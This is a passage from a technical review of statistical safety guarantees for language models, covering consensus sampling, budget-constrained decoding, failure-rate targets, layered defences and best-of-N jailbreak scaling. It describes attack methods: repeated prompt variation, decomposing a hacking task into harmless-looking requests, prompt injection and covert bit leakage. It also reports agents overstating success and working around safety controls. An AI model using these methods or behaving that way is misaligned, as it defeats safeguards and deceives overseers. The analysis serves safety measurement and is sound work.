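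Overlap can be tiny for long texts. If each of two models gives 10% of its probability at every position to tokens that the other never uses, their overlap on 100-token texts is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. If the third model overlaps with neither, the algorithm needs about 52,000 rounds to answer even half the time, and the theorem then allows a risk up to 52,000 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues, whose work on copyright inspired the method, found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Overlap may shrink more slowly with length than in this calculation, since a model given the first half of a text tends to continue in its style.

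Too little overlap between the models' outputs is less of a problem for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other tightly specified answers. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one standard distribution, for example by having large models give hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer. They leave this to future work.

Agreement also offers no protection when all the models fail together. To exploit a planted backdoor, an attacker would need the same backdoor in more than $n - s$ of the models, which is a real obstacle. But some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) work on many models at once. Kalai and colleagues say that in those cases the models themselves must first become safer.

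Evidence on factual errors suggests that shared failures can be common. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer test questions and kept only unanimous answers. The answers it kept were 99.5% correct on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 77% correct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models' errors were clearly far from independent, although the study measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones and used a vote rather than consensus sampling.

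The limit also applies only to each call separately. Kalai and colleagues show that unsafe models can pass at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of hidden information through each answer. That is two bits when $R = 3$, so a system that answers thousands of requests could still leak the 67-bit card number from their test, though it would need at least 34 answers to do so.

### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same $R$ rounds but records every rejected candidate and its chance of acceptance. If all rounds fail, it shortlists up to $s$ candidates with the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from the $n - s$ models that assign that candidate the highest probability, and it returns the candidate with the largest total.

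The risk limit gains a second term:

$$P(\text{harmful output}) \le R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R \rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the average harm probability of the $s$ safest models and $\rho$ is the probability that the fallback returns something harmful. The proof allows $\rho$ to be anywhere up to 1 and relies on $(1-Z)^R$ being negligible. That is reasonable if $Z$ is large. If $Z = 0.1$ and $R = 10$, however, the second term can be as high as 35%, and with the tiny overlaps of long texts it can approach 100%.

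The paper reports that the variant raised the "safe rate" about fivefold. The safe rate is the share of all runs that end with a response from a safe model, so each abstention by the original algorithm lowers its safe rate. The share of runs that end with a response from an unsafe model is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

| Condition | Method | From safe models | Abstained | From unsafe models |
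|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

By this count, the variant released responses from unsafe models about twice as often as the original, but it was much more useful because the original abstained in most runs. The experiment simulated the unsafe models by perturbing the distributions of real ones, and a response from an unsafe model is not necessarily harmful. The result of Kalai and colleagues also applies to the fallback, because a system that must always answer has a worst-case multiplier of at least $1/Z$.

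### A safety budget for every answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost function where the other methods use a second model. It treats writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each token may add a safety cost. An answer is safe if its total cost stays within a budget $d$.

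The usual way to solve such a problem limits the average total cost, as Dai and colleagues did in training. Ji and colleagues instead add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at $d$ and changes with each token's cost $c_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later costs count less, and with $\gamma = 1$ the formula is plain subtraction. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes the same technique in Sauté RL, an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues. Ji and colleagues build on Sauté RL.

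The augmented process assigns the ordinary task cost, a measure of unhelpfulness, while $z_t$ is above zero, and an infinite cost once $z_t$ falls to zero or below. With a budget of 10 and $\gamma = 1$, safety costs of 3, 4 and 5 reduce $z_t$ to 7, 3 and then −2, so the third step triggers the infinite cost. A very safe answer to another prompt cannot offset this, because each answer has its own budget.

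The main theorem is that an optimal policy for this process almost surely stays within the budget if its expected cost is finite. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1, although Ji and colleagues also describe it as a probability approaching one. The theorem holds for the same reason as Peng and colleagues' result on rectified costs, because an infinite penalty with any positive probability would make the expected cost infinite.

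The argument therefore depends mostly on the condition of finite cost, which requires a policy that never exceeds the budget. A plain softmax fails this requirement if any text is over budget. A search procedure that discards candidates can meet it, provided that some answer to the prompt is within budget.

The theorem also requires nonnegative costs, because with negative costs, harmless text later in an answer could restore a budget that earlier text had used up. The experiments used the cost model of Dai and colleagues, whose raw scores are negative for safe answers, so the theorem covers those scores only if the negative values are removed. A second theorem lets the method work with the model's internal activations instead of its text. It shows that the solutions approach the right one as the penalty grows, assuming that the task cost with a finite penalty is bounded and nonnegative and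 that some continuity conditions hold.

InferenceGuard, the practical version, only approximates this optimal policy. It samples several short continuations from the unmodified language model, scores them and extends the best. A small network called a critic predicts whether each partial answer will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. Continuations predicted to go over budget receive a large finite penalty. If no continuation looks safe, the search blocks the tokens that failed and tries others.

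With a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The theorem's condition evidently did not hold in practice for Alpaca. A final check that replaced its over-budget answers with refusals would have brought the rate to 100% by construction, but would have refused about 9% of requests. Beaver's perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, even if the evaluation used all 3,400 test prompts.

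The same cost model both guided the search and measured its success, so the results do not show how many harmful answers it missed. A harmful text that the model scores at zero uses none of the budget. Such errors matter most in jailbreaks, because an attacker looks for them, and Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also combines a reward model with a cost model at inference time, using a penalty weight estimated from a small calibration set, but presents its token-by-token version as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

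### What the proofs take as given

Each proof derives a guarantee about the whole system from the properties of one component. VALID relies on a guide model, and its certificate is informative only where that model assigns forbidden text a much lower probability than permitted text. InferenceGuard relies on a cost function, which a person or a learned model has to supply. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as unavoidable. Each certificate in its own system is conditional on a learned model or a human judgement, and can be formally correct but misleading if that judgement is poor.

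Consensus sampling can run without a definition of harm, but an operator who wants a numerical bound on the risk of harmful output must know how often the safe models produce it. With $R = 10$, guaranteeing at most one harmful output in a billion requires the safe models to average no more than one in ten billion on the same prompt. The theorem does not establish that rate, and testing a model for it directly would take tens of billions of samples for a single prompt.

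## The case that a low enough failure rate is sufficient

Even consensus sampling leaves some probability of harm, and its operator has to decide how much is acceptable. A fourth position treats that decision as the central problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, much as Broadwater did, that safe deployment depends on how often failures occur, not on whether they can. On this view, a developer needs to know the failure rate and bring it below a level that people can tolerate, but does not need a new training objective or a proof.

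### From a rate to a count

If a service answers $N$ queries and query $i$ has harm probability $p_i$, the expected number of harmful outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{failures}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = N\bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average harm probability over the queries that people actually send. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a billion queries a day produces about 1,000 harmful outputs a day.

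Most real queries are innocent, which greatly lowers $\bar p$. If one query in 10,000 asks for something harmful and the model complies with 1% of those, the failure rate over all traffic is one in a million. The same model would have a much higher failure rate among users who make harmful requests more often.

The right statistic for limiting the expected number of harmful outputs is the average probability of harm, not the average reward. For a given average, the expected number is the same whether failures are spread thinly over all prompts or concentrated in a few.

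The target failure rate is the number of failures tolerated in a given period divided by the number of queries in that period. For example, one failure a year over about 315 million requests is a rate of $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$, which roughly matches the $10^{-9}$ target from Emde and colleagues. A service that handles more requests needs a lower rate to stay at one failure a year.

| Tolerated frequency | Target at 10 queries a second | Target at 1 billion queries a day |
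|---|---|---|
| One a day | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| One a year | $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| One a century | $3.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-14}$ |

These targets set an average, so some years will be worse. If failures are independent, a service that averages one failure a year has a 63% chance of at least one in any given year and a 26% chance of two or more. A 99% chance of a year without failures requires a rate about 100 times lower.

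### Weighting failures by severity

A plain count treats all failures alike. To weigh them, one can sum over kinds of failure $k$, each with its own rate $p_k$ and damage $s_k$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = N \sum_k p_k s_k.$$

Suppose a service that answers a billion queries a day insults a user in one of every million answers, or a thousand times a day. The insults are embarrassing, but each does limited damage, and the operator hears complaints and can correct the model. But a single useful answer to someone building a mass-casualty weapon might contribute to thousands of deaths, and the operator might learn of the failure only afterwards. If such an answer is a million times as bad as an insult, keeping the expected damage the same requires a failure rate of one in $10^{12}$, or about one failure every three years.

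The damage also depends on what the recipient could have done without the model. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Its early draft for cybersecurity has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires with it, and how easily attackers can find the technique.

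If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would rate zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often an AI agent behaved in unauthorised or deceptive ways, broken down by severity. OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded the results from 0 to 4.

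| Severity | Meaning or example | Share of tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Overstating success, for example | 13.62% |
| 3 | A reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object | 0.063% (34 flags) |
| 4 | Part of a broader misaligned plan | None |

At a million such tasks a day, the level-3 rate would mean about 630 serious failures. The monitor raised no level-4 flags, but at 95% confidence the true level-4 rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 55 a day. These figures also assume that the monitor correctly classifies what it reviews.

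### Layers multiply only if their failures are independent

Developers do not rely on the model's training alone. Anthropic also uses classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who has access, and monitoring after the fact. A harmful output gets through three layers A, B and C with probability

$$P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}) \times P(C \text{ fails} \mid A, B \text{ fail}).$$

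If the layers fail independently, each layer's failure rate is the same whether or not the others fail, so three layers that each fail on 1% of harmful requests together let through only one in a million. Much of the position's appeal is that no single layer has to be exceptional.

Now suppose that 1% of harmful requests use a disguise, such as an obscure cipher, that defeats each layer half the time. Each layer fails on about 0.5% of the other requests, so its overall failure rate is still 1% and a test of that layer alone would give the same result as before.

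| Number of layers | Harmful requests that get through, if independent | With the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.125% |

With three layers, the true failure rate is 1,250 times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Nearly all the remaining failures involve the disguise, and each new layer of this quality only halves them.

OpenAI tries to avoid such overlap by training the model's refusals on biological requests separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards, to "decorrelate" them. Separate training can keep the layers from sharing the same mistakes, but it protects less against a request whose purpose is hidden from all of them.

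Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes ten sessions in which outside testers from Trajectory Labs used that approach on Claude Fable 5.1, splitting a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. The model and its classifiers let the requests through because Anthropic's policy permits each one separately. Another classifier enforcing the same policy on single requests would presumably have done the same. Four sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to achieve comparable results unaided.

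In some safeguards that look like successive layers, the stages' miss rates don't multiply. In OpenAI's misuse monitor, quick classifiers scan each conversation, and a slower model examines only what they flag. A harmful answer escapes if either stage misses it. If the first misses 2% and the second misses 5% of what it receives, the pair misses 6.9%, which is more than either stage's own rate. This design saves computing and reduces false alarms. OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehaving agents runs alongside the agent's work, so it can stop a conversation but may be too late to prevent the first harmful action.

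Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much one extra layer of defense helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The extra layer was a set of probes that look for injected instructions. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model, with reasoning enabled | Successful attempts, without / with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, without / with probes |
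|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% / 0.39% | 27 / 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% / 0.09% | 7 / 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes removed more than three quarters of the successful attempts, but the attacker still broke more than half of the scenarios it had broken before. With the probes, 2.05% of attempts still succeeded, all of them in 18 of the 40 scenarios, where the success rate was about 4.6%. The other 22 never broke in 200 attempts each, though nearly all 40 would have broken at least once if the successes had been spread evenly and independently. An attacker who finds one of the 18 therefore has more than twice the average chance of success on each attempt.

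### What developers publish

Most published failure rates come from deliberately harmful or adversarial test requests, so they are far higher than the rate over ordinary traffic. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without its extra production safeguards. The model failed to give a harmless response 5.33% of the time when reached directly, as developers' software would reach it. The standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app cut this rate to 0.47%. The strict grading penalised, for instance, a reply that declined to give a drug dose but then explained in detail how to make injecting safer.

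Results also depend heavily on who writes the test. In OpenAI's own evaluation of severe biological requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for safety. In tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives 66% for OpenAI's previous model and over 90% for the best-performing models. A failure to refuse is not necessarily a dangerous answer, so the two scores measure different things. Even so, an operator who used them to forecast failures would get a rate of 0.2% from OpenAI's score and about 17% from SecureBio's.

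Developers also report how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts, and that likelihood rises with every retry. On Gray Swan's benchmark of known prompt injections, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in 15. At 15 attempts, OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra, and Anthropic reports 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The sets of attacks and the safeguards differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough. Against Shade, an attacker that had trained on the test scenarios, Fable 5.1 without probes failed in 9.26% of single attempts, about 90 times its rate on the known attacks.

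Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, and found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure is an upper limit on the cases the monitoring caught, and it is 100,000 times the $10^{-9}$ target. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* explains that ordinary tests cannot confirm such targets because they may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day.

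The developers mostly state their thresholds for misuse in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In practice, this means identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and putting significant obstacles in the way. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different requests) probably exist for any such model, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Both standards concern the attacker's effort, which a per-query failure rate does not measure.

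### A person who can retry

The count $N\bar p$ applies to users who take whatever answer they get, but someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the prompt and keep asking. Two services might both fail once in a million queries. In the first, every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, so an attacker would need about a million tries. In the second, one prompt in a million always produces a harmful answer, so an attacker would need only one try once somebody had found the prompt and shared it.

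Account limits can restore some protection, because failed attempts leave evidence. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance of getting one harmful answer before a ban is

$$S = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $d = 5\%$, $S$ is about 2%, whereas an attacker with unlimited retries would eventually succeed. An attacker who can open 50 accounts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so how well the limit works depends on how well the operator can recognise the same person across accounts.

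The protection is greater when an attack needs many answers. Anthropic expects someone developing a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI is less concerned about a single biological answer that gets past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. If a project requires 30 harmful answers, with $p = 10\%$ and $d = 1\%$, the chance of getting all 30 before a ban is $S^{30}$, or about 8%. As with the layers, this low figure depends on failures being independent. A universal jailbreak that raises $p$ to 90% for every request would raise the chance to 97%.

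The retry objection therefore means that a per-query failure rate cannot be the only target for deliberate misuse. The objection still allows a limit on the chance that a determined person succeeds, but that limit would have to account for retries, extra accounts and shared jailbreaks.

### Harms that are intolerable even once

If a single failure could be catastrophic, even one a century is unacceptable. A failure probability of zero is out of reach, so the requirement has to be a small probability of any failure over a stated period. At a billion queries a day, keeping the chance of any failure in ten years to 1% requires a failure rate of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per query.

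At that level, doubts about the estimate matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose an analysis gives a rate of $10^{-15}$, but there is one chance in a thousand that it overlooked a weakness and the true rate is $10^{-9}$. The expected rate is then about $10^{-12}$, a thousand times the analysts' figure. Further tests of the expected behaviour would hardly change the expected rate unless they also made an overlooked weakness less likely. A low enough failure rate would still be sufficient here, but nobody can estimate the rate reliably enough to apply that criterion.

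An operator can instead reduce the number of queries that could fail. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some dangerous capabilities for vetted users. If only 1,000 queries a day could produce the catastrophic answer, a failure rate of about $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$ would meet the same ten-year limit.

For everyone else, the operator can block a whole category of requests and accept some mistaken refusals. An updated version of the filter in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased refusals by only 0.38%. Mistaken refusals are a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help. On tasks that involved writing a test exploit to confirm a software flaw, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

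## What repeated sampling of safety-trained models shows

Many safety tests draw a single answer per request, so they can't measure how often a model fails on a given request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* drew 10,000 answers per request, using five open models with safety training and 313 unaltered harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The paper compared these samples, drawn at temperature 1, with each model's single greedy answer to the same request.

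| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B did best on both measures, yet the number of requests to which it gave harmful answers rose from one to 56. The models' safety ranking also depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

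If each answer to a request has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being harmful, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The right-hand column is therefore a rough count of the requests whose harm probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The remaining requests could still produce harmful answers, because 10,000 harmless samples show only, at 95% confidence, that the harm probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

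If the judge's labels are correct, anyone who can automate 10,000 queries could get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B to most of these requests. This is a much stronger result than the fact that a softmax gives every output a nonzero probability. But the experiment cannot show how much the average-reward objective contributed, because it did not compare models that differed only in their objective. Part of the increase also comes from switching from greedy decoding to random sampling, so one sample at temperature 1 would have been a fairer baseline.

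### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The usual summary of such an experiment is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts yields a harmful output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that repeated sampling changes the quantity being estimated, and that more sampling can raise the success rate of any attack under this definition. An ASR@N value therefore means little unless N is reported with it.

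*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced the best-known attack of this kind and tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench. A program varied each request at random, sent it to the model, had a classifier check the answer, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, gave a harmful answer to 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, compared with 0.6% for a single attempt with the unmodified request. The rate after 10,000 attempts was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had refused every unmodified request. An open model with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts harmful answers as the model writes them, still gave harmful answers to 52% of requests.

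Varying the prompt matters more here than sampling randomly from the model. On three of the models, 500 attempts with varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the same prompt. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An operator cannot fix the problem by switching to greedy decoding, because small edits to the prompt still change the model's output probabilities.

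Most successful prompts did not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful response about 20% of the time. For text prompts at temperature 1, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are low for a jailbreak but far higher than the original request's chance of producing a harmful response. An attacker with such a prompt needs only a handful of further tries to get another harmful response.

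An attacker can also combine sampling with a search for a better prompt. Standard search attacks use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt, then generate one greedy answer. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) instead sampled many answers from the prompts the search produced. With the same amount of computation, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, and it matched the original success rates with as little as a hundredth of the computation. They also found that many of the search methods hardly changed how harmful the model's outputs were.

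Training can change these results substantially. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a training defence against best-of-N jailbreaking with 7,200 attempts per request. The defence cut the success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. Other defences did about as well on Gemma2-2B, and one of them reached 8%. On Llama2-7B, the success rate against another defence rose only from 17.3% after 1,200 attempts to 22.0% after 7,200. Most of the requests that never succeeded must have had a harm probability well below 1 in 1,000 per attempt, so training had greatly lowered that probability for many requests, but not for all of them.

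Both target models in that test are old and small, and the models that Hughes and colleagues attacked are two years out of date. The effect seems to persist in newer models at a much lower level, judging by Claude Fable 5.1's results on prompt injection, a related but different threat.

### Why the average grows more slowly than any single request

Take one request with harm probability $p$ per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them fail to produce harm is

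$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on the data from best-of-N jailbreaking and found exponential decay for each request. Averaged over requests, however, failure to elicit harm declined far more slowly.

The difference arises because the probability $p$ of a harmful output varies widely between requests. Suppose a test contains an easy request with $p = 0.01$ and a hard one with $p = 0.0001$.

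| Attempts | Success on the easy request | Success on the hard request | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

By 1,000 attempts, the easy request has almost certainly produced harm, and nearly all further growth comes from the hard one. Averaging the two probabilities first would give 99.4% instead of the correct 54.8%, because their mean is 0.00505, and a request with that probability of harm per attempt would almost always produce harm within 1,000 attempts.

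A real test set has many requests, and a common assumption is that their harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Its parameter $a$ controls how many requests lie close to zero: the smaller $a$ is, the more there are. The average chance that $N$ attempts all fail is then

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+N-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}.$$

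The factor $(1-p)^N$ simply adds $N$ to the exponent of $1-p$, so the top integral has the same form as the bottom one. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(m) = (m-1)!$ for whole numbers. For large $N$ the last fraction is close to $N^{-a}$. When $a = 1$, for example, it is exactly $1/(b+N)$. So

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a},$$

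which is a power law with exponent $a$.

After $N$ attempts, most requests that have not yet produced harm have $p$ below about $1/N$. If $p$ follows a Beta distribution, the share of requests with $p$ this small is proportional to $N^{-a}$, which explains the result without the integral.

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 4$, the mean harm probability is 9.1%. The table compares this case with one in which every request has exactly that probability.

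| Attempts | ASR@N if requests differ | ASR@N if all requests are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% |

Beyond about 100 attempts, each tenfold increase leaves around 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken.

The Beta distribution is convenient but not essential for deriving the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $a$ appears exactly when the density of harm probabilities behaves like $p^{a-1}$ near zero. Their result also explains an exception in the 2024 data, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so none had the extremely low harm probability that slows the rise in the average.

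### A fixed exponent or a drifting one

A developer who can make only 100 attempts per request but expects attackers to make 10,000 needs to know how fast ASR@N approaches 100%. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve $-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = cN^{-a}$ directly to their measurements. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is nearly $1 - \text{ASR@}N$, so this is the same power law. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

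In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed in January to fit the distribution of harm probabilities instead of the curve. They make $n$ attempts on each request, count the successes, and choose the $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most probable. They then extend the measured rate with

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^a.$$

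If 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $a = 0.4$, the formula predicts $1 - 0.3 \times 0.398$, or 88%, within 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, the method's predictions from 100 attempts were off from the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. The naive method fails because it predicts that any request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

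The fitted curves also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation of the request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt, overtook it by the 15th, and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000. A developer who patched only the attack with the highest single-attempt success rate would have left open the one that worked better over many attempts.

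*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputed the fixed exponent. If the difficulty of a request is $E = -\log p$, where $p is its harm probability, each additional unit of difficulty divides $p$ by about 2.7. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with difficulty above $E$ shrinks like $e^{-aE}$. Requests that produce no harmful output in $N$ attempts have a difficulty above roughly $\log N$, so their share again shrinks like $N^{-a}$. In Biroli's model, difficulties follow a bell curve, whose tail gets steeper further out, so the exponent keeps rising as $N$ grows.

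Biroli derived this from an analogy with physics, in which the model has to cross a barrier to reach a harmful answer. Part of the barrier depends on the request, and part changes at random each time the request is varied. Five fitted parameters describe the whole test set. With the values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

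Biroli fitted each forecasting model to at most 100 variations of each of 400 requests, then predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models, the bell-curve forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other. Under stricter judges, the bell-curve model was still the most accurate and a plain power law was the least accurate.

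The forecasts by Feng and colleagues show a slight sign of the same drift. Nine of the 12 were too low, two were too high and one was exact, and a rising exponent would make forecasts too low. Their average error was still below two percentage points, so a Beta fit is good enough for a tenfold extrapolation of the overall rate. The dispute matters more for the hardest requests, because if the exponent rises, a power law overstates how many of them the model will still refuse under a much larger attack.

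In Biroli's fits, instruction tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's typical harm probability from about 49% to about 1.2%, but it also raised the standard deviation of request difficulty from 0.32 to 1.76. At that spread, a request two standard deviations easier than the typical one still has a harm probability of 41%, compared with 0.04% for a request two standard deviations harder. Tuning therefore hardly helped on some requests. The comparison between the two models is rough because Biroli set the strength of the random variation separately for each and relied on an imperfect judge.

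Findings also disagree about very large numbers of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that exponential decay replaces the power law under strong attacks. They explained this by how likely the model is to answer each request safely. If that chance comes arbitrarily close to 1 for some requests, the average chance that all $N$ answers are safe decays as a power law. If it never exceeds some limit $s$ below 1, the average shrinks like $s^N$ times a power of $N$. For Llama-3.2-3B under an optimised attack, the chance of a safe answer peaked at around 0.9, and $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.5%.

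Biroli replied that any finite test set produces such a change. Once the number of attempts exceeds $1/p$ for the hardest request in the set, that request accounts for most of the remaining failure rate, and the chance that every attempt at a single request fails decays exponentially. The change came later in larger random subsets of the 400 requests, as this explanation predicts.

The two accounts are compatible. A softmax gives every request some positive probability of a harmful answer, so even the safest request in a finite set has a chance of a safe answer below 1, and exponential decay must appear after enough samples. A strong attack makes it appear sooner by making harmful answers fairly likely even for the safest request. The exponential phase is evidence to a defender of weakness on every request if a strong attack caused it, but otherwise it reflects only the size of the benchmark.

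The choice of judge complicates both accounts. With Biroli's main judge, the exponential phase on the smaller Qwen model began at roughly 100 attempts. A stricter judge moved the start beyond 10,000 attempts, to about 20,000 according to the fitted model.

### False positives under repeated sampling

Judge error is the main objection to this whole line of evidence. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless answers, and does so independently each time, then a model that never produces harm has an apparent success rate of

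$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

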